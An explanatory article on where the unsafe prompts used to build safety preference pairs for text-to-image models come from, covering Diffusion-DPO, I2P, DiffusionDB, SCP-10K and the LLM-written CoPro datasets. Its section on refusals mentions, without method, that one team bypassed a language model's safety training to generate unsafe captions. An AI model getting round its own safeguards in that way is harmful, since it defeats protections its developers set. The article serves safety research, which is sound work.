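# Where the Unsafe Prompts in Text-to-Image Safety Training Come From

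## What is a safety preference pair, and why does it need an unsafe prompt?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Much of the safety research on these models uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models. Its developers trained the early versions on more than two billion captioned images from the web and left violent and sexual material in. The models can therefore produce such material, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) showed that they sometimes do so when nobody has asked for it.

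A filter on the prompt or on the finished image can stop some of this, but as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *AlignGuard*, anyone with a copy of an open model can switch the filter off. Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train the base model (the generator before safety training) further until it produces a harmless picture when given a harmful request.

One common way to train a text-to-image model for safety uses safety preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt and two images, a safe one that the model should learn to prefer and an unsafe one that it should learn to reject. The prompt is normally an unsafe prompt, meaning one that asks for a harmful image or tends to produce one. Developers need thousands of pairs. Liu and colleagues found no suitable set for image generation when they began their work, so they generated their own.

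### How the model draws, and how pairs change it

Nearly all of this work concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, the program takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the timestep, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are preset numbers that fix how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains at that step. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, receives the noisy image, the timestep and the prompt $p$, and predicts the noise. Its error on the image is

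$$\ell_\theta(x_0) = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, p) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

and training lowers the average of this error over many images, prompts, timesteps and draws of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of what the network predicts, typically over 40 or 50 steps. The prompt steers each step. In the usual arrangement the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. At no point does the process check whether the request is acceptable.

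Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a training method from work on language models. It adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, with no separate model to score them. A diffusion model offers no practical way to calculate how probable a given image is, so the diffusion version, Diffusion-DPO, uses the noise-prediction error as a stand-in. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the loss in full. Write $x^+$ for the safe image and $x^-$ for the unsafe one, $\ell_\theta$ for the error of the model in training, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ for the error of a frozen reference copy, normally the base model. Then

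$$\Delta = \big(\ell_\theta(x^+) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big) - \big(\ell_\theta(x^-) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\, \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\, \Delta\big)$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to $\Delta$ (Lei and colleagues use 5,000), and $T$ is the total number of timesteps. $\lambda_t = \log(\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2)$ measures how much signal remains relative to noise at step $t$, and the weight $\omega$ depends on $\lambda_t$. Each image has its own noise sample, $\epsilon^+$ or $\epsilon^-$, and training averages the loss over pairs, timesteps and noise.

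When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss falls as $\Delta$ becomes negative, which happens when the model becomes better than the reference at denoising the safe image or worse than the reference at denoising the unsafe one. A model that denoises a kind of image well under a prompt is also more likely to generate that kind of image from that prompt.

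The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it can improve even when both errors rise. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Diffusion-SDPO* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the standard way. The model got worse at the preferred images, but more slowly than at the rejected ones. To address this, they reduce the rejected image's influence on training whenever it would make the model worse at the preferred image. They studied general preferences rather than safety pairs, but the loss is the same, and their result suggests that the rejected image can drive much of the training. They also note that the loss can be used with flow-matching models, a related design that several newer generators use.

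### A street fight, from prompt to training signal

Suppose a developer wants the model to stop drawing brawls. Liu and colleagues' procedure starts with a concept, a single harmful word or idea such as "fight". A language model turns the concept into an unsafe prompt, such as "two men trade punches outside a bar at night", and the base model draws the unsafe image from it. For the safe image, a language model rewrites the prompt without the harm ("two men share a joke outside a bar at night"), and Liu and colleagues generate an image from the new prompt. *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a softened prompt to edit the unsafe image.

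The program now adds noise to both pictures and has the model denoise each one under the original prompt, which describes the punches. It then adjusts the weights so that the model's error on the picture of the joke falls relative to its error on the picture of the punches. Both pictures show the same two men in the same bar at night, so they differ mostly in the violence, and the training signal concentrates on that difference.

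Liu and colleagues tested how much this closeness matters. When the preferred image was plain black, classifiers flagged 21% of the trained model's images as unsafe. The figure fell to 16% when the preferred image was the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it, and to 7% when it was a matching safe picture. The full method also trains on the same two images under the safe prompt, so that the model does not learn to ignore prompts in general.

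Suppose the base model fails to draw the fight and instead produces two men standing outside a bar with their hands in their pockets. The developer still has a prompt and two images, and the loss still starts at $\log 2$, but both images are harmless. Training pushes the model away from one harmless scene and towards another, perhaps from hands in pockets to smiles. If the two images were identical, the two pushes would initially cancel on average. In either case, the pair carries no information about violence. Lei and colleagues likewise call a "clear safety contrast" crucial for DPO.

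Such pairs can enter a training set unnoticed. *AlignGuard* labels images by their prompts, so any image the model generates from an unsafe prompt counts as the unsafe one in the pair. Many prompts in an earlier collection, CoPro, did not lead to unsafe images, so Liu and colleagues had a different language model write a new set, CoProV2.

Ruan and colleagues label the images instead. They score each one for quality, subtract a penalty for harm, and prefer the image with the higher total. Their penalty model learns to give any two harmless images nearly the same penalty, so quality decides which is preferred. If an unsafe prompt fails to produce a harmful image, the pair therefore teaches only image quality. The dataset deliberately includes 3,000 pairs from clean prompts to protect image quality, but the model has to learn safety from the 7,000 pairs with harmful prompts.

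Whether an unsafe prompt produces a harmful image also depends on the model that generates it. Lei and colleagues gave 500 of their unsafe prompts to three generators and used a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, to check the results. It found harmful content in 78% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 84% from its larger successor SDXL, and 91% from FLUX.1-dev, a more recent generator that follows prompts more closely. They therefore generated their training images with FLUX.1-dev, although they trained the other two models. Ruan and colleagues likewise generated images with SDXL to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and colleagues generated images with the model they meant to train, which at least guarantees that the model can produce the rejected image.

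### Prompts that name the harm and prompts that do not

The street-fight prompt is an explicit prompt because its wording names the harmful content. An implicit prompt looks harmless but still produces a harmful image. For example, a request for a moody oil painting of an alley after closing time would be an implicit prompt if the model kept adding people fighting.

Implicit prompts exist because the model reproduces associations from its training images, regardless of what the user intended. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a short, neutral prompt about the human body and changed only the nationality. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity across 50 countries, but over 75% did for Japan. They traced the difference to the model's training images, which came from the web. Searching those images with the prompt for Japan returned almost only sexual material.

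The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to how useful it will be for building preference pairs, because a violent-sounding prompt may produce a tame image and a bland one may produce a harmful image. The developer has to generate the images and look at them.

### Counting unsafe images

Checking tens of thousands of images by eye is slow and unpleasant, so researchers use classifiers. The standard measure is the inappropriate probability (IP), the share of images generated from a prompt set that classifiers flag as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues introduced it together with I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts from Stable Diffusion users. They generated ten images for each prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either the Q16 or NudeNet classifier flagged it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an IP of 0.39.

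Q16 covers harm in general. It builds on CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into comparable lists of numbers (embeddings). *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes Q16 as matching an image's embedding against a fixed set of stored embeddings to decide whether the image is safe. Its definition of harm comes from a study in the United States in which people rated photographs from immoral to moral on a five-point scale, where an average below 2.5 counts as inappropriate. Those photographs included hardly any nudity, so Q16 detects nudity poorly. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, covers nudity instead.

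Q16 flags too many images as inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the combined classifier's false-positive rate is roughly the share of images it still flagged after their strongest suppression of harmful content. That share was 0.09 overall, ranging from 0.06 for sexual content to 0.14 for violence. If the classifiers missed no inappropriate images and had a false-positive rate of 0.09, the measured share of 0.39 would correspond to a true share of about 0.33. When a prompt set has a low IP, most of the flagged images may be false positives.

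Classifiers also miss unsafe images. Lei and colleagues compared the combination of Q16 and NudeNet with human judgement, using the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The combination scored 0.88 on images from I2P prompts, but 0.61 on subjects it has no labels for, such as propaganda and political misinformation. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), NudeNet performed worse on AI-generated images than on the real photographs it was trained on. The image classifiers in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) caught 99.5% of the sexual images that people marked as unsafe, but only 58.8% of the violent ones.

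An either-or rule also doesn't show which classifier flagged an image. For one set of machine-written prompts in *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), the average success rate was 0.51 with NudeNet and 0.12 with Q16, so a high combined figure would have reflected almost entirely nudity. Classifier settings also differ. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, and other teams may use different criteria. IP is most useful for comparing prompt sets within one study, on one base model.

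### Kinds of harm and sources of prompts

The harm categories that most later datasets use come from the same 2023 work: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues did not present the list as complete, and they noted that what counts as inappropriate varies between cultures. Liu and colleagues divided all seven categories into 723 concepts. Lei and colleagues added propaganda, political content and intellectual property infringement. The categories can overlap, since a picture of a bleeding man could belong under violence, self-harm or shocking images.

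Developers get prompts for these categories from three main sources. The first is prompt logs, which record what users typed into an image generator. Developers can search these logs for requests that led to harmful pictures. The second is language models, which can write unsafe prompts, usually from a list of concepts. The third is red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail. It produces adversarial prompts, which are written or optimised to get a harmful image. Some projects combine these sources. *From Seed to Harvest*, for example, used AI to expand a set of human-written prompts.

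Four properties matter in comparing the sources: the IP of their prompts, the share of prompts that are implicit, the harm categories they cover, and how closely they resemble real user requests. A set can do well on one property and badly on another. For example, a list of blunt demands for violence might have a very high IP but contain no prompts that would get past a simple word filter.

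## How are unsafe prompts collected from what users have typed?

Much of the user-written text in image-safety research comes from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat service. In 2022, members could type a prompt into one of the server's channels, and a bot would run the model and post the images for everyone there to see. Two public collections preserve these prompts. Lexica is a website where visitors can search Stable Diffusion images and read the prompt behind each one. DiffusionDB is a dataset that researchers can download whole.

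Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) built *DiffusionDB* by saving the chat channels as web pages. A program then matched each picture to its prompt, its settings, the time, and the username of the person who requested it. The dataset holds 14 million images and about 1.8 million different prompts, 98.3% of them in English.

The server banned illegal, hateful, sexual and violent images, and Stable Diffusion's filter blurred pictures it classified as sexual. Wang and colleagues chose the server partly because of these rules, but the rules are a drawback for anyone looking for unsafe prompts. Members knew that moderators and strangers could read their requests, and people who wanted something forbidden could run the open model on their own computers and leave no record. Wang and colleagues still found unsafe images that the filter and the moderators had missed, and signs that some members were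 making misinformation and non-consensual pornography.

Picking the unsafe prompts out of 1.8 million is hard to automate. Wang and colleagues scored every prompt with a classifier for toxic and sexual language and every image with a classifier for sexual content, then labelled 2,000 prompts and 5,000 images by hand to check the scores. Only 36% of the prompts that the text classifier flagged were unsafe, and it missed about a third of the unsafe prompts. Only 32% of the images that the image classifier flagged were unsafe, and it missed about 70% of the unsafe images.

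### I2P: searching by picture

Schramowski and colleagues built I2P from Lexica in September and October 2022. They chose search terms to describe each of their seven harm categories. For harassment, the terms were "mocking", "bullying", "threatening" and "harassment". A script sent each term to Lexica and copied the prompts used to generate the top 250 images.

At up to 250 results per search term, the stated 26 terms allow at most 6,500 entries. The published list has only 25 terms, one for hate and four for each of the other categories, which would allow 6,250. Some images came up under several terms, and 4,703 different prompts remained after the team removed duplicates. If every search returned 250 results, about a quarter of the entries were duplicates.

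The team inspected the results by hand and then used Stable Diffusion to generate ten images from each prompt. The published dataset gives the share of those images that the classifiers flagged, and marks a prompt as "hard" if that share was at least half.

Lexica did not look for the search term in the text of the prompts. It used CLIP, the model that turns images and texts into comparable embeddings, and ranked the stored images by how similar they were to the term. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

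$$s(q, x) = \frac{f(q) \cdot g(x)}{\lVert f(q) \rVert \, \lVert g(x) \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the search term, $x$ is a stored image, and $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. The calculation does not use the prompt that produced the image.

Searching by picture favours prompts that have already produced a harmful-looking image, however they are worded. Suppose a Discord user asked for a moody oil painting of an alley after closing time, and the model added two men fighting. A search for "violence" would rank that picture highly, and the innocent prompt would end up in I2P. If another user asked for a fight outside a bar but got two men with their hands in their pockets, the search would probably miss the picture, even though the prompt names the violence. I2P contains so many implicit prompts because they were collected this way, and a text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts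 in I2P as toxic.

A weakness of this method is that Lexica found each prompt through a particular picture, and the same prompt can give a different picture each time. If a prompt produces a picture of a fight once in ten attempts, that one picture is enough to get it into the set, but a developer who uses the prompt again will usually get a harmless image. Schramowski and colleagues therefore warn that the prompts are not guaranteed to produce inappropriate images.

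A ranked search also returns its top 250 images even if fewer than 250 match well. For a subject that few Discord users had generated images of, those near the bottom of the list may have had little to do with the search term. The ranking depends on what CLIP associates with a word, so it probably works better for "vandalism", which has a recognisable look, than for "humiliation", which depends on what is happening between people. I2P covers only images that show tangible acts, so the method was not applied to harms such as misinformation, where a picture can look ordinary.

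I2P's category labels come from the searches too. A prompt is labeled "self-harm" because a self-harm search term retrieved its picture, and a prompt retrieved by terms from two categories has both labels. Hate had only one search term, so that category can contain at most 250 prompts, compared with up to 1,000 for each of the others.

Discord users typed I2P's prompts for their own purposes, and Schramowski and colleagues supplied only the search terms. Some later papers wrongly describe the prompts as human-designed or partly machine-written. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024), which reused the set to test video generators, correctly traces the prompts to Lexica. Their origin affects what the set can show. A prompt that a researcher designs to cause harm reflects what the researcher thought of, whereas many of the people who typed I2P's prompts may not have wanted a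 harmful picture.

Schramowski and colleagues made I2P as a benchmark. In its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, they write that people should use it only to measure inappropriate output from image generators. This restriction has a practical basis, because if a developer trains and tests a model on I2P prompts, a good score may only mean that the model has learned those particular prompts.

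### Unsafe Diffusion: adding text from a message board

Qu and colleagues (2023) also searched Lexica for *Unsafe Diffusion*. Their set combines 404 prompts from Lexica with 500 sentences from the message board 4chan and 30 prompts that they made from a template.

The Lexica searches used 66 keywords in five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The keywords came from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator, academic research, commercial moderation tools and anti-hate organisations. About six prompts per keyword remained after cleaning, compared with about 180 per search term in I2P.

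The template is a sentence asking for a detailed painting of a person, with a gap in the middle. Qu and colleagues filled the gap with each of 30 phrases that name a harm. They modelled the sentence on popular Lexica prompts, so its form is close to what users type, but they supplied the harmful content themselves.

4chan is an anonymous forum known for toxic and racist posts. Qu and colleagues started with a large collection of posts and filtered it in three steps, which Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, summarise:

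1. They used Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic language, to find toxic posts.
2. They kept sentences whose grammar matched that of captions in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions written by people.
3. They generated an image from each remaining sentence, used an image-and-text model called BLIP to score how well the two matched, and kept the 500 sentences with the highest scores.

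The 4chan posts needed all this filtering because the people who wrote them were talking to one another, not requesting images. A typical post might be an insult or a complaint, and it may make sense only as a reply to the post above it. It often describes nothing an image generator could draw. Someone writing a prompt, by contrast, normally names a subject and often a style.

The filtering did not fully solve the problem. Leng and colleagues took 50 of the 500 sentences and had several generators draw each one ten times. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80% of the images were damaged, meaning they showed meaningless shapes or just words from the sentence. With the faster Turbo version, 66% were damaged.

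The researchers then replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones and tried again. The rates hardly changed, at 75.5% and 66.5%, so most of the damage came from the form of the sentences. But Leng and colleagues had picked the 50 for their varied and complex language, so the rate for all 500 may be lower.

Schramowski and colleagues had run into the same difficulty earlier. They first tried to reuse RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text fragments for testing language models, but many of the resulting images contained only jumbled letters. They instead collected prompts that people had written for an image generator.

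An image of jumbled letters is useless as the rejected image in a safety preference pair, and classifiers do not reliably detect such images. In Leng and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation tool labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. This would make those prompts seem less dangerous than they might be with another generator. In Schramowski and colleagues' trial, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 40% of the images from toxic text fragments, about the same share as for I2P, even though many of those images showed only letters.

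The result also depends on the generator. Leng and colleagues tested five models that combine image generation with a language model's text processing, and none produced damaged images from more than 5% of the unsafe sentences. A developer training such a model could get usable images from the 4chan sentences, but those sentences would still poorly represent what people ask image generators for.

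The two sources also differ in wording. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that explicit sexual words dominate the 4chan prompts, while prompts from Lexica, I2P and DiffusionDB are more often about art and only hint at sex. An average over all of Unsafe Diffusion therefore mixes two quite different kinds of text.

### SCP-10K: searching by wording

Unlike I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, which were built for testing, SCP-10K is a dataset of training pairs. To build it, Ruan and colleagues wrote a list of harmful words and had GPT-4 pick out DiffusionDB prompts whose meaning included something on the list, working from the text alone. These prompts became the dataset's 7,000 harmful-prompt pairs. The 3,000 clean pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images.

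A language model is useful here because a word list can flag harmless prompts, such as a request for a studio portrait that includes the word "shot" or a request for a painting of a blood orange. A model that reads the whole prompt can set these aside. It can also recognise a violent scene described in unusual words.

But GPT-4 received only the text, so it would classify the request for an alley after closing time as harmless, despite DiffusionDB's record of the fight in the resulting picture. I2P and SCP-10K ultimately draw on the same Discord server, but I2P's search favours prompts that led to a harmful-looking picture, while SCP-10K's favours prompts that describe something harmful. SCP-10K is therefore likely to contain a larger share of explicit prompts, although Ruan and colleagues do not report the share.

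DiffusionDB stores images with their prompts, so it could also be searched for prompts that produced unsafe images. Wu and colleagues did this on a small scale. They took prompts whose images had already been flagged as unsafe and sampled 200 each from I2P and DiffusionDB. Every prompt chosen this way has at least one flagged image, but the flags depend on the classifier's accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' image classifier was wrong about most of the images it flagged. Requiring both a harmful meaning and a flagged image would remove many false alarms, but it would also remove the implicit prompts.

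If users rarely asked for a certain kind of harm, a search of their logged prompts will find few examples of it. Ruan and colleagues suspect that this happened with illegal activity, the category in which their trained model did worst, and suggest deliberately adding more examples.

SCP-10K also overlaps with the benchmark that Ruan and colleagues used to test their model, which consisted of 1,000 I2P prompts. To train the penalty model used to label their pairs, they gathered 15,000 harmful prompts from sources including I2P and DiffusionDB, generated images from them, and asked GPT-4o to judge how harmful the images were.

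Some of the 7,000 harmful prompts in SCP-10K may also be in I2P, because Lexica and DiffusionDB both copied prompts from the same Discord server in 2022. Ruan and colleagues do not say whether they checked for this. The overlap could be small, but the possibility makes their I2P scores weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar prompts than scores on an independent set would be.

### Unsafe prompts in ordinary preference data

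Ordinary users wrote the prompts in Pick-a-Pic, the source of SCP-10K's clean pairs, so some are sexual or violent. Developers use the dataset to make image generators follow prompts more closely and produce more attractive pictures. Its second version has about 850,000 pairs of images for 59,000 prompts, and each pair is labeled with the image a person preferred.

*Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared a base model with a version trained by DPO on the full dataset. Each model generated 200 pictures for each of three short prompts about women. None of the prompts requested anything sexual, though one was mildly suggestive. Three of the researchers labelled every picture as harmful or harmless, and the majority label was used.

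Training on the full dataset raised the rate of harmful images by at least 30% for all three prompts. Yang and colleagues do not say whether this means 30 percentage points or 30% of the original rate, which could be a much smaller change. Either way, the model became more likely to produce harmful images for people who had not asked for them.

A likely explanation is that someone who types a sexual prompt and chooses between two images will often prefer the one that shows more clearly what they asked for. DPO then moves the model towards that image, which can make the model less safe. A safety preference pair with the same prompt can make it safer, because the preferred image leaves out the sexual content.

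Yang and colleagues also trained a model on a much smaller selection of about 5,000 pairs. They chose pairs in which one image was clearly better than the other, and favoured prompts that were varied and well written. They had GPT-3.5 rate the prompts and told it to give sexual, violent or similar content a score of zero. The resulting model produced fewer harmful images than the base model.

Removing the unsafe prompts may not have caused this result, because the selected data differed from the full dataset in several other ways and the training run was shorter. Yang and colleagues tested only prompts about women and girls, which they chose because those words are common in Pick-a-Pic, so the results may not carry over to other subjects or to violence.

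A developer building safety pairs therefore needs to screen any general preference data before adding it to protect image quality. Ruan and colleagues say they chose pairs in which both images were safe. The unsafe prompts that screening removes are real requests, and the developer could pair them with safe images for safety training.

### Licences, consent and access

The Discord server's rules placed every generated image under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use a work for any purpose. Wang and colleagues released DiffusionDB, including its prompts, under the same licence. Schramowski and colleagues released I2P, whose prompts came from the same server, under the MIT licence, which is also permissive. However, they noted that the licence covers only the information they had added and that they do not own the copyright in the prompts.

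A licence to reuse pictures is also different from consent to appear in a dataset of harmful requests. In I2P's datasheet, Schramowski and colleagues answered "N/A" to questions about whether the people who wrote the prompts knew about the collection, agreed to it, and could later withdraw their consent. This matters most for implicit prompts, because someone who asked for a painting of an alley might be surprised to find their words in a dataset called Inappropriate Image Prompts.

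Prompts can contain personal information too. Members of the server were told not to share any, but a few prompts in I2P name real people. Wang and colleagues replaced the usernames in DiffusionDB with hashes, which are strings of characters computed from the names and hard to convert back. They did this because some prompts may be sensitive and linking them to their writers could cause harm.

This protection is limited because the same username always gives the same hash, so all of one person's prompts remain linked. Anyone who knows a username can also calculate its hash and look up that person's prompts, unless Wang and colleagues mixed in a secret value before hashing, which they do not mention.

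DiffusionDB has a form for reporting harmful content, which people can also use to take down their own images, and I2P's creators accept removal requests by email. But deleting a prompt from the original dataset does not delete copies that other teams have already added to new datasets.

The copies also let researchers keep using the prompts regardless of what happens to the websites they came from. I2P links to each prompt's page on Lexica, but the dataset also contains the text. Two teams have used such copies without needing to search Lexica again. Ruan and colleagues were still drawing on DiffusionDB in 2025, and in 2026 Leng and colleagues reused the 404 Lexica prompts from Unsafe Diffusion along with 220 from I2P.

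The drawback of I2P and DiffusionDB is that their prompts date from 2022, when Stable Diffusion was new and its users were still learning how to write for it. Schramowski and colleagues said they would not update I2P without a substantial reason. Newer generators handle longer and more conversational requests, so prompts from 2022 may not show how people now ask for harmful images.

The companies that run image generators are in a better position to learn how often people request unsafe images. A company can record every request to its service, including those its filters refuse, which would never appear in a public gallery of finished images. I2P, Unsafe Diffusion, DiffusionDB and SCP-10K contain nothing from such private logs. Their user-written prompts come from people who were posting in public, on a server that banned most unsafe images. The datasets are evidence that people typed certain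 unsafe prompts, but they can't be used to estimate how common such requests are when people type in private.

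## How do language models write unsafe prompts?

When a prompt log has too few examples of some harm, such as counterfeiting, a language model can write more. The developer typically asks it for short captions about each concept on a list, then uses each caption as a prompt for an image generator.

### CoPro: captions built around a word list

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) made the CoPro (Concepts and Prompts) dataset to train *Latent Guard*, a filter that blocks unsafe prompts before they reach the generator. The filter compares a prompt's embedding with those of forbidden concepts, so it can catch rewordings that a list of banned words would miss. Training it required thousands of prompts, each labelled with the harmful concept it contained. The filter takes only text as input, so the team could build the training set without generating any images.

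Mixtral 8x7B, an openly released language model, did the writing in three steps:

1. The team showed it some harmful terms from a category and asked for 50 more groups of terms. This produced a list of 578 concepts, and they generated another 145 in the same way for testing only.
2. For each concept, the model wrote captions of up to 20 words, ten at a time. Each had to describe a scene and contain the exact concept word.
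3. The model rewrote every unsafe caption as a safe one.

The instructions for the second step explained that the work was safety research and asked for captions without notes or comments. They also ruled out captions in which the concept appears only as a written word, such as on a protester's placard.

The team then made two more versions of each unsafe caption to test the filter. In one, a language model replaced the concept with a synonym. In the other, a search program replaced it with a string of text that the generator's text encoder treats as nearly equivalent.

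CoPro contains 56,526 unsafe captions, about 78 per concept. The 578 concepts have 32,528 for training, 3,000 for validation (used to set the filter's threshold) and 8,172 for testing. The 145 test-only concepts have another 3,000 for validation and 9,826 for testing. Equal numbers of safe, synonym and adversarial versions bring the total to 226,104, the figure usually given for CoPro's size. Anyone building safety preference pairs would mainly want the unsafe captions and their safe partners, since the synonym and adversarial versions differ from the originals only in the concept.

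The filter relied heavily on the safe captions paired with the unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe prompt as more dangerous than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. When they trained it without the safe captions, AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on captions containing the original concept words, and from 0.914 to 0.607 on captions that used synonyms instead. Apparently the filter needed training on nearly identical sentences with and without the harm to learn which part was harmful.

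But the pairs may not match as closely as that suggests. The paper describes the third step as removing the harmful concept and leaving the rest of the sentence alone, but the actual instructions called for a very positive statement and allowed it to be the opposite of the original. Two men trading punches outside a bar might become two old friends embracing there, which changes the mood as well as removing the violence. If a developer turns such captions into images, a model trained on them could become biased toward cheerful pictures in general.

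Lei and colleagues gave a narrower instruction for their own dataset, Sage, telling the language model to replace the harmful object or action with a neutral one and keep the background and style identical. They also changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They used 0.9 for unsafe prompts, to get varied scenes, and 0.3 for the safe rewrites, to keep the edits small.

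### CoProV2: firmer instructions and a new writer

CoPro's instructions required a concept word but not a harmful scene, so Mixtral could follow them exactly and still write a prompt for a harmless picture. The sample captions that came with the instructions were also tame. Six of them concerned a gun, and none showed anyone being hurt. The captions focused on atmosphere, such as rain and neon lights, and one described the smell of gunpowder, which a picture can't show.

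Liu and colleagues released *AlignGuard* in 2024 under the name SafetyDPO and revised it in 2025. They wanted pairs of images, so tame captions were a bigger problem. They kept all 723 concepts but rewrote the instructions, which now explicitly require every caption to be offensive, violent or sexual and cut the maximum length from 20 words to 15.

The new instructions also cover words with more than one meaning. A language model asked for a caption about "shoot" might describe a film crew at work, so the instructions tell it to choose a harmful meaning whenever the word has one. They include good and bad sample captions for a word with both an innocent and a sexual meaning, and for guns, where a caption about children playing with toy guns is a bad example.

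The team also replaced Mixtral with Mistral-Nemo, a smaller and newer open model. The resulting set, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. That is about 33 pairs per concept, fewer than half as many as in CoPro. The instructions for the safe rewrite did not change, so the safe prompts may still be more cheerful than they need to be.

The IP rose from 0.23 for CoPro to 0.43 for CoProV2. Liu and colleagues attribute CoPro's low IP to the limits of the model that wrote its prompts, but they changed the model and the instructions together, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Giving Mixtral the new instructions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the instructions alone.

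The test set is also limited, because the same language model wrote the training and test prompts from the same instructions. CoPro kept 145 concepts out of training, but CoProV2 trains on the full list. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning one language model's writing habits. The team wrote 8,000 extra test prompts from 200 new concepts, which test whether a model can handle new subjects, but probably not a new writing style.

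### What refusals do to the data

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests, so a model asked for a violent or sexual caption may return an apology or an explanation instead. If a script saves that text as a prompt, the image generator will draw something harmless from it, and the prompt-image pair is wasted. Deleting the refusals shrinks the dataset, probably most for the most severe concepts, because a model is more likely to refuse those than milder ones such as a bar fight.

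Softened wording is harder to detect because the output looks like a normal caption. Given the concept "fight", a model that softens its wording could describe two men walking away from a fight. The caption would pass a simple check for the word "fight", but a picture of it would show no violence.

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, compared how five open models of similar size write unsafe prompts. Each model rewrote ordinary captions as unsafe prompts, following instructions to use explicit and vulgar language. The team then counted the prompts that contained swear words and ran text classifiers on them all. They used Detoxify, which detects abusive language, and BART, a general language model that estimated how well the labels "toxic" and "violent" fit each prompt.

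| Writer | Detoxify, toxicity | BART, "toxic" | BART, "violent" | Prompts with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 63% | 70% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 68% | 79% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 63% | 52% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 74% | 48% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.1% | 46% | 43% | 0% |

Giakoumoglou and colleagues interpret Phi-4's near-zero toxicity as a sign of frequent refusals. Gemma seems instead to have softened its prompts. They contained little abusive language, yet their "toxic" score from BART was the highest of all, above Mistral-Nemo's. This suggests that Gemma wrote about harmful subjects in polite words, and its lower "violent" score suggests that the scenes were milder too. BART's scores may be unreliable, though, since even Phi-4's output scored 46% for "toxic".

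A politely worded prompt can still be useful for safety training. An image generator draws the people, objects and actions in its caption, and a swear word adds little to the picture. A plain description of a stabbing could therefore make a better training prompt than a stream of insults, even though it would score lower on Detoxify and on the profanity count.

Some developers deal with refusals by choosing a language model that seldom refuses, and both *AlignGuard* and the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues used Mistral-Nemo. Others weaken or bypass the model's safety training. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) used a known bypass technique on Llama 3.1 8B to produce the ViSUv2 dataset.

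A language model that complied with the request did not always write an unsafe caption. Poppi and colleagues classified 17.2% of the captions meant to be unsafe as safe. They used the same Llama model to write and classify the captions, which could hide some failures, but human reviewers agreed with 86% of its text labels in a sample of 1,000 caption-image pairs. Poppi and colleagues also labelled the images separately and found that in 39% of the pairs, either the caption or the image was unsafe, but not both.

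CoProV2 has no such check. If 17.2% of its 15,690 training captions were harmless too, that would be about 2,700 captions. The true number may well be lower, since Mistral-Nemo wrote more explicitly than Llama in the five-model comparison.

### Comparing writers on validity, variety and cost

Lei and colleagues tested three writers before building Sage. They measured validity as the share of unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 2, Meta's text safety classifier, classified as unsafe. They also measured how much the probability of "safe" rose after the writer rewrote a prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured repeated wording with Self-BLEU, where lower is better.

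| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 82.1% | 88.5% | 94.2% |
| Rise in "safe" probability | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Cost per 1,000 | about $0.05 | $0.25 | $0.15 |

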